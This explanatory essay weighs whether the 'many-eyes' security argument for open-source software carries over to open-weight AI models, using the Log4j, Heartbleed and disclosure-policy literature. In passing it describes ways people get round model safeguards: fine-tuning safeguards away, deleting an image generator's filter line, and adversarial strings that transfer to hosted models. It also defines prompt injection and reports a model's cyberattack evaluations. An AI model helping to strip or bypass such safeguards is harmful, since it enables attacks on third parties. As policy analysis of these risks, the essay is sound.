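# Dangerous AI capabilities and software vulnerabilities under public scrutiny

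## Software vulnerabilities, model weights and dangerous capabilities

Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software, which is the set of instructions that programmers write. Many programmers believe this openness makes the software safer, because a flaw is more likely to be found when many people can look for it, and one repair then serves every user. Supporters of downloadable AI models extend this "many-eyes" argument to them, saying that outsiders who can probe a released model will find and fix its faults. Critics answer that the most worrying thing outsiders find may be an ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, rather than a fault. Judging between these views requires knowing how people find and repair flaws in ordinary software, and what an AI model consists of.

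### One vulnerability from start to finish

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not want. A notorious one was in Log4j, free, open-source software that records what a computer system is doing. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and programmers have built it into thousands of other programs. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the official US account of what went wrong. It was the first inquiry by the board, which the US government set up to study major security incidents.

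The vulnerability entered Log4j in July 2013, when a member of the open-source community requested a feature that let it look up information held elsewhere while writing a log entry. The same person supplied the code, which the volunteers reviewed and accepted. The feature did not guard against lookups to a hostile server, so an attacker who could get the right text into the log, for instance by typing it into a login box, could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

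More than eight years later, on 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the foundation by email. The email described the problem, pointed to the faulty code and included a proof of concept, a small demonstration that an attack works. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A maintainer needs an exploit to reproduce the fault, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break in.

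The volunteers had a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability, under review by 29 November and added it to the source code on 5 December. It restricted where the lookups could go. A test version followed a day later. On 9 December, before the official release, the Chinese security company BoundaryX posted a warning on the social network WeChat with a partly obscured screenshot of an exploit. Anyone who compares old code with new can see what the maintainers changed and can often work out what was wrong. Because the post analysed the test version, the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to guess that someone had found the flaw this way, though it could not confirm this. The foundation brought its release forward and published the patched version on 10 December.

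Attackers moved at least as fast. One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare counted 400 attempted attacks a second. Although the flaw had existed for eight years, the Board found only one trace of its use before 9 December, two days of activity at the start of the month that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

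After the maintainers published the patch, every owner of a copy of Log4j still had to find it and install the new version, and no list existed of where the software was running. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on this work. The attention also drew in more researchers, who found further vulnerabilities, and owners who had already upgraded had to install three more upgrades by the end of December. Ransomware gangs were still exploiting the original vulnerability in early 2022. The Board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Somewhat to its surprise, it also found less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted, although no one collects complete figures.

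### Why the patch comes before the publicity

The Alibaba engineer wrote to the maintainers rather than the press. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker of a flawed product before telling the public, so that a patch is ready when the flaw becomes known. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is a standard manual from CERT/CC, a centre that has long acted as a go-between for finders and makers. CERT/CC describes the process in its simplest form as finding a vulnerability, then repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

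The order of repair and disclosure matters because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they hear of it, while users who hear of it before a patch exists can do little except switch the program off or try to block the attack at the edge of the network. Software makers and the people who find flaws therefore often agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the details private. However, the Apache Software Foundation judged an embargo impractical for Log4j because so many organisations used it, and the foundation's volunteers discussed the repair in public.

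One reason not to keep a flaw secret permanently is that someone else, possibly an attacker, may find it independently. CERT/CC warns that this can happen however well the first finder and the maker behave. Another reason is that makers can be slow. In CERT/CC's experience, finders who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have no choice but to publish in order to force the maker to act. CERT/CC itself sets a 45-day limit, which it adjusts in some cases, such as when a threat is especially serious.

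All of this assumes that the maker can write a patch and that users are able and willing to install it. That is usually a fair assumption for software, though installation can be slow, as it was with Log4j.

### What weights are and who controls them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a computer program, but people wrote very little of what makes it work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces the rest. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text or other data. When it makes errors, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. After many adjustments, the weights together turn a question into a useful answer.

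Anyone who has a model's weights effectively has the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that running a model also takes the architecture, which is code specifying how the units connect, and inference code, which feeds the input through the network. Developers who release weights normally release the architecture with them, and outsiders can easily write the inference code.

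A reviewer could not read a model's weights the way the Log4j volunteers read their code. One obstacle is size. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Reading one a second would take nearly 89,000 years. The larger obstacle is that the reader would learn almost nothing. Source code is written in a language designed for people to read and write, and each line has a purpose that a colleague can check. The Alibaba engineer could point to the faulty lines, and the volunteers could change those and leave the rest alone. A single weight has no purpose of its own. What a model knows about chemistry, for example, is spread over a vast number of weights, many of which also help it translate French or add up a bill, so a reviewer could not single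 out the faulty ones.

The closest equivalent to editing the source code would be to change the training data and retrain the model. Outsiders can seldom do that. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" for such models. Developing a leading system from scratch also now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

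An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet and get answers back. Much of the later argument depends on who controls each copy. The developer of a hosted model controls all of them, so it can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, and replace the model for everybody at once. The developer of an open-weight model controls only the copies on its own machines. It can publish an improved version, but each person with an old copy decides whether to switch, and nobody can recall the old copies. A licence does little to change this. Moonshot attached commercial conditions to Kimi K3, but Seger and colleagues observe that, for model licences in general, breaches are hard to trace once the files are public, and someone planning serious harm will hardly worry about breaking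 a licence.

People who download a model can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, or a law firm on contracts. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by the same method as the original training but takes much less time and money. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. Seger and colleagues estimate that someone who has taken a graduate course in machine learning would have roughly the skill required. Some hosted models also allow fine-tuning, but their developers can inspect the data that customers supply, which they can't do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

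A person can alter a model's weights without being able to interpret them. They do this with examples, which affect the model's behaviour as a whole, so they have to test the model afterwards to learn what else has changed.

### Capabilities and safeguards

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as building exploits or helping to make a pathogen, that would let a user cause serious harm. A safeguard is anything that stops the model from using that capability on request. It is easy to mistake a safeguard for a lack of capability, because the model's behavior looks much the same from outside in both cases.

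A model trained on a large amount of program code and security writing may be able to turn a description of a vulnerability into a working exploit. To avoid giving everyone access to this ability, its developer can fine-tune the model on examples of declining such requests. A user who asks for a way into an unpatched Log4j server then gets a refusal. Most of what the model learned about exploits is still in the weights, but the extra training has changed when the model uses it. The developer may also add a filter, which is software separate from the weights that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. Seger and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a filter that users could remove by deleting a single line of code.

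A model that refuses to build exploits may still be able to build them. Finding out what a model can do takes elicitation, the search for prompts, tools or fine-tuning that bring a capability out. Government evaluators work on this basis. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a vulnerability and measures how often it can develop a complete exploit. For comparison, the evaluators also ran hosted American models. They switched off the safeguards that are on in the public versions because, NIST explains, they wanted to measure maximal capability rather than willingness.

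The American developer Anthropic bases a product line on the same distinction. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced the previous pair in June and gave that version of Mythos, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of organisations that defend networks and run infrastructure.

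Unlike the Log4j flaw, a mistake that let strangers run their own code, a dangerous capability can be something people want, as the demand for the unrestricted version shows. Writing exploits mostly takes programming skill and knowledge of how programs fail, which people who repair software need as much as those who attack it. Moonshot argues in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own systems, including old ones that get little attention.

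Downloadable models already have this skill. In the assessment of Kimi K3, the evaluators gave the model a foothold in a simulated, deliberately vulnerable company network. It completed a 32-step attack in one of ten tries, and Moonshot later released the weights, the trade publication TechInformed reported. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, even after the company had removed hacking-related material from the training data, according to AsiaOne.

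The engineer who found the Log4j vulnerability knew whom to email, and the recipients could change the code. It is less clear what happens after many people examine a downloadable model and find that it can build working exploits.

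## The case that open scrutiny secures models as it does software

An outsider found the Log4j flaw, volunteers fixed it, and the patch was free to every user. According to the many-eyes argument, this is how open code gets safer. Supporters of open-weight models have adopted almost the same argument from software, so it matters how well it holds for software.

### Raymond's law

The best-known version of this argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wanted to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that volunteers were writing in public. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond describes how the project's leader, Linus Torvalds, released new versions frequently, sometimes more than once a day, and treated users as fellow developers. Raymond summarized the lesson as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called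 it Linus's Law. Stated more carefully, the law is that with enough testers and developers, somebody will soon pin down almost any problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody.

Open scrutiny works only if many people look for bugs. Each user runs the program differently and brings different skills, so an extra tester improves the odds that even the hardest bug will be simple for someone. People also have to repair what others find. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who understands a bug is often not the one who first noticed it, and that finding it is the harder part. Finders and fixers can work in parallel because they need to talk to a coordinating developer but hardly at all to each other. The repair then has to reach users, so the maintainer puts it into the next release, which everyone can install. Frequent releases also keep people from chasing bugs that someone has already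 fixed.

Raymond was writing about bugs in general, and his chapter does not discuss attackers. Applying his law to security also requires assuming that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, so that openness gives them little. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrets are fragile, and that a system whose safety depends on one has no other protection once the secret is out. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which draws lessons from computer security for AI, adds that a system is vulnerable because of the flaw, not because someone published an attack. How well the assumption holds depends on how often attackers find the same flaws independently.

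Schneier also gives more weight than CERT/CC does to publication as a way to get slow software makers to act. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), he recalls that companies started to patch quickly only when researchers routinely published everything, and he thinks the threat of publication is still what makes them patch.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Soldiers have long believed the opposite, that disclosure helps the enemy. In a 2004 article summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Together, the answers give four cases.

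| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire argues that software usually differs from a military base in how many times an attacker can try. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives the fall, or sees someone else fall in, can avoid it and tell others where it is. A hacker can buy a copy of a mass-market program and attack it at home as often as needed, at almost no cost, and so find the hidden traps. The same reasoning counts against relying on secrecy for a hosted AI model, since anyone with an account can keep probing it until something works.

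The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better defences, and spreads those defences to other people who need them. Swire thought one or more of these assumptions often fail in practice, so secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates admit. Disclosure does most good where a product has a great many users, where nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching the hostile ones, and where no chain of command can order the friendly users to act. Log4j, whose maintainers had no list of who was running it, fits this description. So does a downloadable model, which is perhaps the best theoretical reason for extending the argument to AI.

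The claim about attackers is the hardest to check. Swire compared it to the theory that share prices already reflect everything anyone knows, public or private. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that attackers don't need to know everything, only enough, and that outsiders can hardly tell how well the underground trade in flaws works. Swire replied that if attackers need only know enough, they are closer to fully informed than the comparison suggested, which is a reason to disclose more.

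### How well the law has held for software

Raymond's evidence for Linus's law was mostly that Linux had not collapsed. He reasoned that if the law were false, undiscovered bugs should have brought down a system so complicated and changed by so many people. A stricter test is whether finding and fixing a program's vulnerabilities starts to use them up. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found no good evidence that it does. The data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, as if each program held so many flaws that removing a few made no difference.

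In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter set out to answer Rescorla with better data. They chose OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long put security first and record every change publicly. They gathered the vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 from the project's own security page and four public databases, then searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each one had first appeared. This gave them 140 vulnerabilities over fifteen releases. Of these, 87 (62 per cent) were already in the first release studied. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last release had also not changed since the first, which makes that share less surprising.

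These old vulnerabilities became scarcer. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models of the kind engineers use to predict product failures, and one fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate of reports fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found an estimated 67.6 per cent of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the seven and a half years. So scrutiny made the program safer, but slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people found had lasted at least 2.6 years.

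The study has limits, most of which Ozment and Schechter point out. They had no record of how many people were looking for flaws or how hard, so some of the decline could reflect waning interest. When a patch fixed several flaws and the details were missing, they counted it as one, which may make the decline look steeper than it was. On the other hand, they gave OpenBSD no credit for changes that made its remaining flaws less harmful. They also picked a system with unusually careful developers, who had audited the code extensively before the study began. That is closer to what Raymond called cathedral-building, in which a dedicated few scrutinize the code for a long time, than to review by a large number of strangers.

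Later work supports the main result. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, covering 263 vulnerabilities. They found that almost every release had fewer vulnerabilities per line of code than the one before, although new code was not reliably safer than old. They also studied the web browser Firefox, where half the vulnerabilities lasted more than 308 days, compared with 477 for OpenBSD. They suggest that Firefox's much larger community of developers may be one reason for the difference, as Raymond would have predicted. But inspecting a browser is different from inspecting an operating system, and Firefox had far more vulnerabilities for its size.

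The evidence supports the claim that a program improves when people keep looking for flaws and fixing them, and openness helps if it brings more of that work. It does not show that open code is safer than closed code. *Is open source security a myth?* compares published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used packages, some open and some closed, and reports no significant difference in how vulnerabilities came to light or how makers patched them.

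### Heartbleed and the replies to it

In April 2014, a bug known as Heartbleed showed how little scrutiny some important code had received. It was in OpenSSL, an open-source library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. The bug, in a feature added in 2012, let attackers read private parts of a server's memory, including in some cases the keys that prove a site is genuine. Netcraft, an internet research company, found the feature switched on at 17.5 per cent of sites using encryption. Li, Weaver and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted sites had been exposed. The code had been public the whole time, and Datamation's *Does Heartbleed disprove open source is safer?* noted that this was the kind of bug Raymond's saying seemed to rule out.

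Some defenders replied that the system had worked, since someone did eventually find the bug. A reader of mathbabe's *Does OpenSSL bug prove that open source code doesn't work?* (2014) compared this to saying that the Titanic's lifeboats worked. Another defence interprets "shallow" more narrowly. A commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, read Raymond as promising only that people deal with a bug quickly once they know about it, not that they find it easily. This reading saves the saying but gives up much of its appeal. Raymond expected both finding and fixing to be quick, and Torvalds had told him that finding was the bigger challenge.

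A better reply is that Linus's law requires "enough" eyeballs, and OpenSSL did not have them. What happened after Heartbleed fits this. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 the number of changes per month had tripled, the code had become much simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. This also suggests that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has been looking. The programmer Jeff Atwood, in Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, still believes that public code is likely to get better review than code only ten employees can see, but calls Heartbleed a turning point for the law. Publishing code allows people to inspect it, but whether they do depends on their time, skill and money, and the same would be true of a model.

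### The argument moves to AI

AI researchers took up these ideas in 2019, after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the full-sized version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts how critics also used computer security terms to criticize OpenAI.

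Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but saw them as a reason for openness, so that researchers could expose malicious uses and guard against them: "Similar to information security research, it is necessary for these tools to be accessible". A team at the University of Washington had already built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, to study the threat and help people build tools against it. They published the code, gave the weights of the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone some months later. They reasoned that malicious actors could easily build their own model, that defenders need to know the attack, and that security through obscurity does not work.

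Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to try to show that attackers could do the same, in which case OpenAI's delay in releasing it would achieve nothing. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay lasted several months, when researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month. But that month gives the software's maker time to write a patch, and it is less obvious what OpenAI could have done in a month to make GPT-2 safe to release.

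By 2024 the comparison had become part of Meta's strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, likened its downloadable Llama models to Linux, which had overtaken its closed competitors, and claimed that open models could be as good as closed ones and also safer. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt much of this but grant part of the safety claim. Researchers everywhere can attack an open model to look for weaknesses, test it for prejudice or dangerous advice, and publish what they learn so that other developers can use it. The company behind a closed model decides who may test it and what they may do, and everyone else has to trust its account of the results.

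### The letter of July 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the case. Nvidia published it with 25 signatures. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models on safety grounds. Much of the letter concerns competition, cost and American leadership. The security argument takes up two paragraphs and combines claims that should be assessed separately, because each can be true or false independently of the others.

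One argument is that Raymond's law applies to models. The signatories write that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, find their vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They cite open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and say that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen the models society relies on.

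They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, so that they can detect, simulate and respond to new threats. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had to analyse the logs of a break-in that same month, and turned to open models it could run itself after commercial closed ones refused, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. This argument does not depend on outsiders finding faults in the models, because the flaws that matter here are in the defenders' own software. The letter says that open models allow people to discover and remedy vulnerabilities "across many teams", but does not make clear whether these are flaws in the models or flaws that the models help people find.

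The signatories also argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that attackers can breach or misuse them too. They add that if a few companies control all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure. These are fair reasons not to assume that closed models are safe, but they do not show that open models are safer.

The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", namely that developers lose control of the weights they release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They then say prohibition is the wrong response, but do not explain how the safeguards and improvements they expect from the community would reach copies that are hard to trace.

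The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both offer mostly closed models. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gave a total above 270 and also listed Amazon. Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks in a company position statement, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Axios points out that many of these positions are what commercial interest would predict. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models that only it holds. OpenAI's signature fits that pattern less well.

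### Where the argument needs a repair that reaches everyone

Outsiders can test an open-weight model for faults and publish what they find, whether or not anyone can repair those faults. The complaint that closed models fail unseen is also only about finding faults. Defenders who use a capable model to inspect their own software need to patch that software, but they don't need anyone to repair the model.

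The rest of the many-eyes argument depends heavily on repair. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders because makers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads easily, through automatic updates or a single change to a website. Schneier's point about pressure also assumes that the maker can fix the product but would rather not. Someone who improves open-source software can send the change back to the project for everyone's benefit, but Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this with an open-weight model, because they can't predict what a change will do without understanding and experimenting with the training data. They can adjust their own copies or ask the developer for a better version.

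If attackers would have found a flaw anyway, publishing it does less harm, but that doesn't make publishing useful to defenders. When attackers already know about a weakness and defenders can do nothing with the news, Swire's model classes the disclosure as "public domain", meaning that it maklittle difference to either side. The disclosure fits the model's "open source" category only if it leads to a better defence that reaches the people who need it.

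## The case that a dangerous capability has no patch

People running Log4j had a good reason to install the patch, since the flaw exposed their own machines to attack. Critics of open-weight release doubt that people running AI models have the same incentive. When outsiders discover that a model can do something dangerous, the person running a copy may be the attacker, who would have no reason to install a fix.

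### Who wants the fix

A software vulnerability puts the data and machines of the person running the program at risk, so the maker mostly has to write a patch and tell people about it. A dangerous capability harms someone other than the model's owner. If the owner uses a model to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit and break into a server, the hospital or bank that runs the server may suffer a great deal. The developer can publish a new version that lacks the ability or guards it better, but this helps only if people holding the old version switch. The people who most need to switch don't want to, because, as Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023, malicious users have an incentive not to adopt safety improvements.

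Even if a developer removed exploit-building from the weights entirely and posted the new file the next day, the old file would still work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a host's powers, such as cutting off access, do not extend to downloaded copies. "No patch" therefore means that the developer may be able to write a patch but cannot make an attacker install it.

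*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone who has deliberately removed a safeguard is unlikely to install an update that restores it.

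Seger and colleagues add that harmless users may also have a reason to stay on the old version. A software patch usually keeps everything a program did before and may add improvements, whereas a safety update to a model often takes something away. An artist who uses an image generator to produce nudes, for instance, will not want a version that refuses. Such users may also keep quiet about a way around a safeguard because they want it to keep working. This weakens the many-eyes argument at an earlier stage, since Linus's law relies on people reporting the bugs they notice.

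Supporters of open release accept much of this. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, conclude that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, but they count the inability to roll models back or force updates as a net negative. They suggest that the problem may shrink with time, because attackers will find newer models more useful, and those models, especially hosted ones, will be better monitored. That seems plausible for a scammer who wants more convincing emails, but less so for someone whose requests a monitored service would block. If an old model gives enough help with making a pathogen, it will still give that help in five years, even if better models are available.

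### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A vulnerable program has 1,000,000 installations, and a model with a dangerous capability has 1,000,000 downloads, 100 of them by malicious users. Each maker publishes a fix, and 95 per cent of users install it, but none of the model's 100 malicious users does.

| | Vulnerable program | Model with a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
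| Copies in use | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Copies that pose the problem | 1,000,000 exposed to attack | 100 in malicious hands |
| Copies updated | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Problem copies left | 50,000 | 100 |
| Share of the problem removed | 95% | 0% |

For the program, the number of exposed copies is N(1 − u), where N is the number of installations and u is the share of owners who install the patch, so every increase in u helps. For the model, the number of dangerous copies is M(1 − m), where M is the number of malicious holders and m is the share of them who update. The overall update rate does not appear in this formula. If every honest holder updated and no malicious holder did, the overall rate would be 99.99 per cent and all 100 dangerous copies would remain. A developer's accurate report of that rate would therefore be almost no evidence of safety.

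The program isn't necessarily the bigger worry just because its 50,000 exposed installations outnumber the 100 malicious copies. An exposed installation is a possible victim that an attacker still has to find. Someone with a malicious copy can use it against many victims, including some of those installations. They can also pass the file on, so the number of dangerous copies may grow after the fix comes out.

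The example's assumption that m is zero is pessimistic. A malicious user might install the new version because it is better at other things, though they could keep the old file as well. An early fix also does some good, since people who visit the official download page later will find only the safer version. Past withdrawals and updates are the evidence for whether developers manage this in practice.

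### Flaws that spread downstream

Many holders of an old version will be companies that have built products on it. Seger and colleagues describe how a company can use a model for a task it was never tested on, fine-tune it, or connect it to other software. AutoGPT, for example, is an open-source program that lets OpenAI's models work through a large task by responding to their own follow-up prompts. In each case, the product inherits the original model's flaws, which may include bias, dangerous capabilities, or susceptibility to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them. Fine-tuning can also bring back a flaw that the developer had fixed.

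When the developer publishes a fix, each of these companies has to adopt it. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that people who build on open-source software fail to apply patches more often than not, even when the licence requires it. Many do not know they are running an old version, and sometimes the new one does not work with the rest of their system. With AI models, a company that has fine-tuned the old weights also has to repeat its training and testing on the new ones.

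Casper and colleagues describe how an open-weight model often passes through many rounds of modification and redistribution in several countries. Any participant can introduce a harmful behaviour that later users don't know about. If the final product does harm, it may be hard to say who is responsible.

Some flaws even appear in models that share no weights. Seger and colleagues report that researchers used two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The same strings also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could at least change their hosted models for all users.

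The downstream problem is serious, but most of these companies would rather have a safe product than a flawed one. The problem resembles the one with Log4j, and better notices, component lists and automatic updates would help. But these measures would do nothing about the 100 malicious copies in the example.

### How software compares with other fields

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether AI was similar enough. In 2020 they set out the factors that determine whether publishing knowledge helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it.

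How much publishing research helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other, and, if not, on whether they can use it. They have to come across the research and understand it, and they may still need money, equipment and other skills to do any harm. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, they can learn how to evade a detection system from its design.

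Disclosure may not help defenders, who may already know about a weakness or be unable to act on it. A warning about one flaw among many hidden ones is valuable, but if a technology has only one obvious misuse, the warning is redundant. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Some weaknesses are so basic to a system that no superficial change will remove them. Others, such as a flaw in door locks, have to be fixed on every door.

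Software does well on most of these counts. Its flaws are easy to patch. They are also in constant supply and usually easier to find than a scientific discovery, so attackers may well have found a given flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe compared software with fields where defense is harder.

| What someone publishes | What it gives attackers | What defenders can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A way in that they might have found anyway | Write a patch, often within weeks, and send it out automatically |
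| A flaw in master-key systems | A way to make a key that opens every door | Replace the locks, building by building |
| Research on making a pathogen | Help in producing a virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if they can |
| Research on enriching uranium | Help in building a bomb | Very little |

In 2003, the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Blaze wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which building managers find useful. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, although it followed normal practice in Blaze's own field, computer security. For pathogens, publication may be worthwhile if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably soon, but that depends on the disease, and decades of work have produced no vaccine for HIV.

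Nuclear engineering is the most lopsided of these cases. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but the research would hardly have helped them protect their own, because knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that basic facts about blast and fallout help with civil defence, and that nuclear weapons can deter an attack.

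They judged AI to be fairly different from software, mainly because its misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. The comparison also helps explain why the incentive to repair is reversed. Vulnerable software or a faulty lock belongs to the potential victim, who wants it repaired even if the repair costs too much. A dangerous capability in a downloaded model belongs to the person who might misuse it, as the centrifuge blueprint does. Publishing a safer version of the model is like publishing a less useful blueprint and hoping that people will throw the old one away. Unlike a centrifuge design, though, skill at building exploits can also help defenders find holes in their own systems.

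Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is more cautious than later uses of it might suggest. They call their analysis preliminary and argue "tentatively" that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more so than in computer security, but they do not claim that it usually does harm. They considered mainly deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so they offered the framework as only one input to decisions about publishing. They were also writing about AI research in general, not the release of weights. Three years later, Seger and colleagues applied the framework to highly capable models and also called the conclusion tentative. They noted that the balance varies with the model, its use and the parts the developer releases, and that defences may improve.

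### Software owners who do not patch

The contrast with software is less sharp than the argument suggests, because unpatched computers harm third parties too. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that people who neglect updates endanger other computers on the network as well as their own, since a virus can spread from their machines.

Sometimes an attack barely harms the device's owner. In 2016 attackers used large numbers of hijacked internet-connected cameras and video recorders to flood Dyn, a company that helps direct internet users to websites, with traffic. Schneier (2016) told the US Congress that the owners did not care about the vulnerability, because their devices still worked and they could not tell that attackers were using them. The manufacturers did not care either, because they had moved on to selling newer models. *Security Economics of the Internet of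 Things* (Schneier, 2016) calls this insecurity an externality, an effect of a purchase that falls on other people, and compares it to invisible pollution. The problem has continued since then. Constantin (2026), in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, describes a network of hijacked devices, most of them in the United States, that attackers use to scan for vulnerabilities within hours of their disclosure.

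Security patches, like AI updates, can take something away. Patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, could slow a machine by up to 30 per cent, according to *COMMAND* (2022). *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) observes that when a patch hurts performance, an owner may rationally skip it and hope that everyone else installs it. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) finds that legal and regulatory requirements are among the strongest incentives for organisations to install patches promptly, which suggests that self-interest is often not enough to make them do so.

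For ordinary users, the difference between software and models is one of degree, but for attackers it is much larger. The owner of a hijacked camera doesn't care about the patch but wouldn't oppose it. If the manufacturer could install one automatically, the owner would probably never notice, and the attacker would lose control of the camera. But someone who uses a downloaded model to attack other people has every reason to resist an update, and can do so by keeping a copy of the old file.

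### Capabilities that are harmful only in some hands

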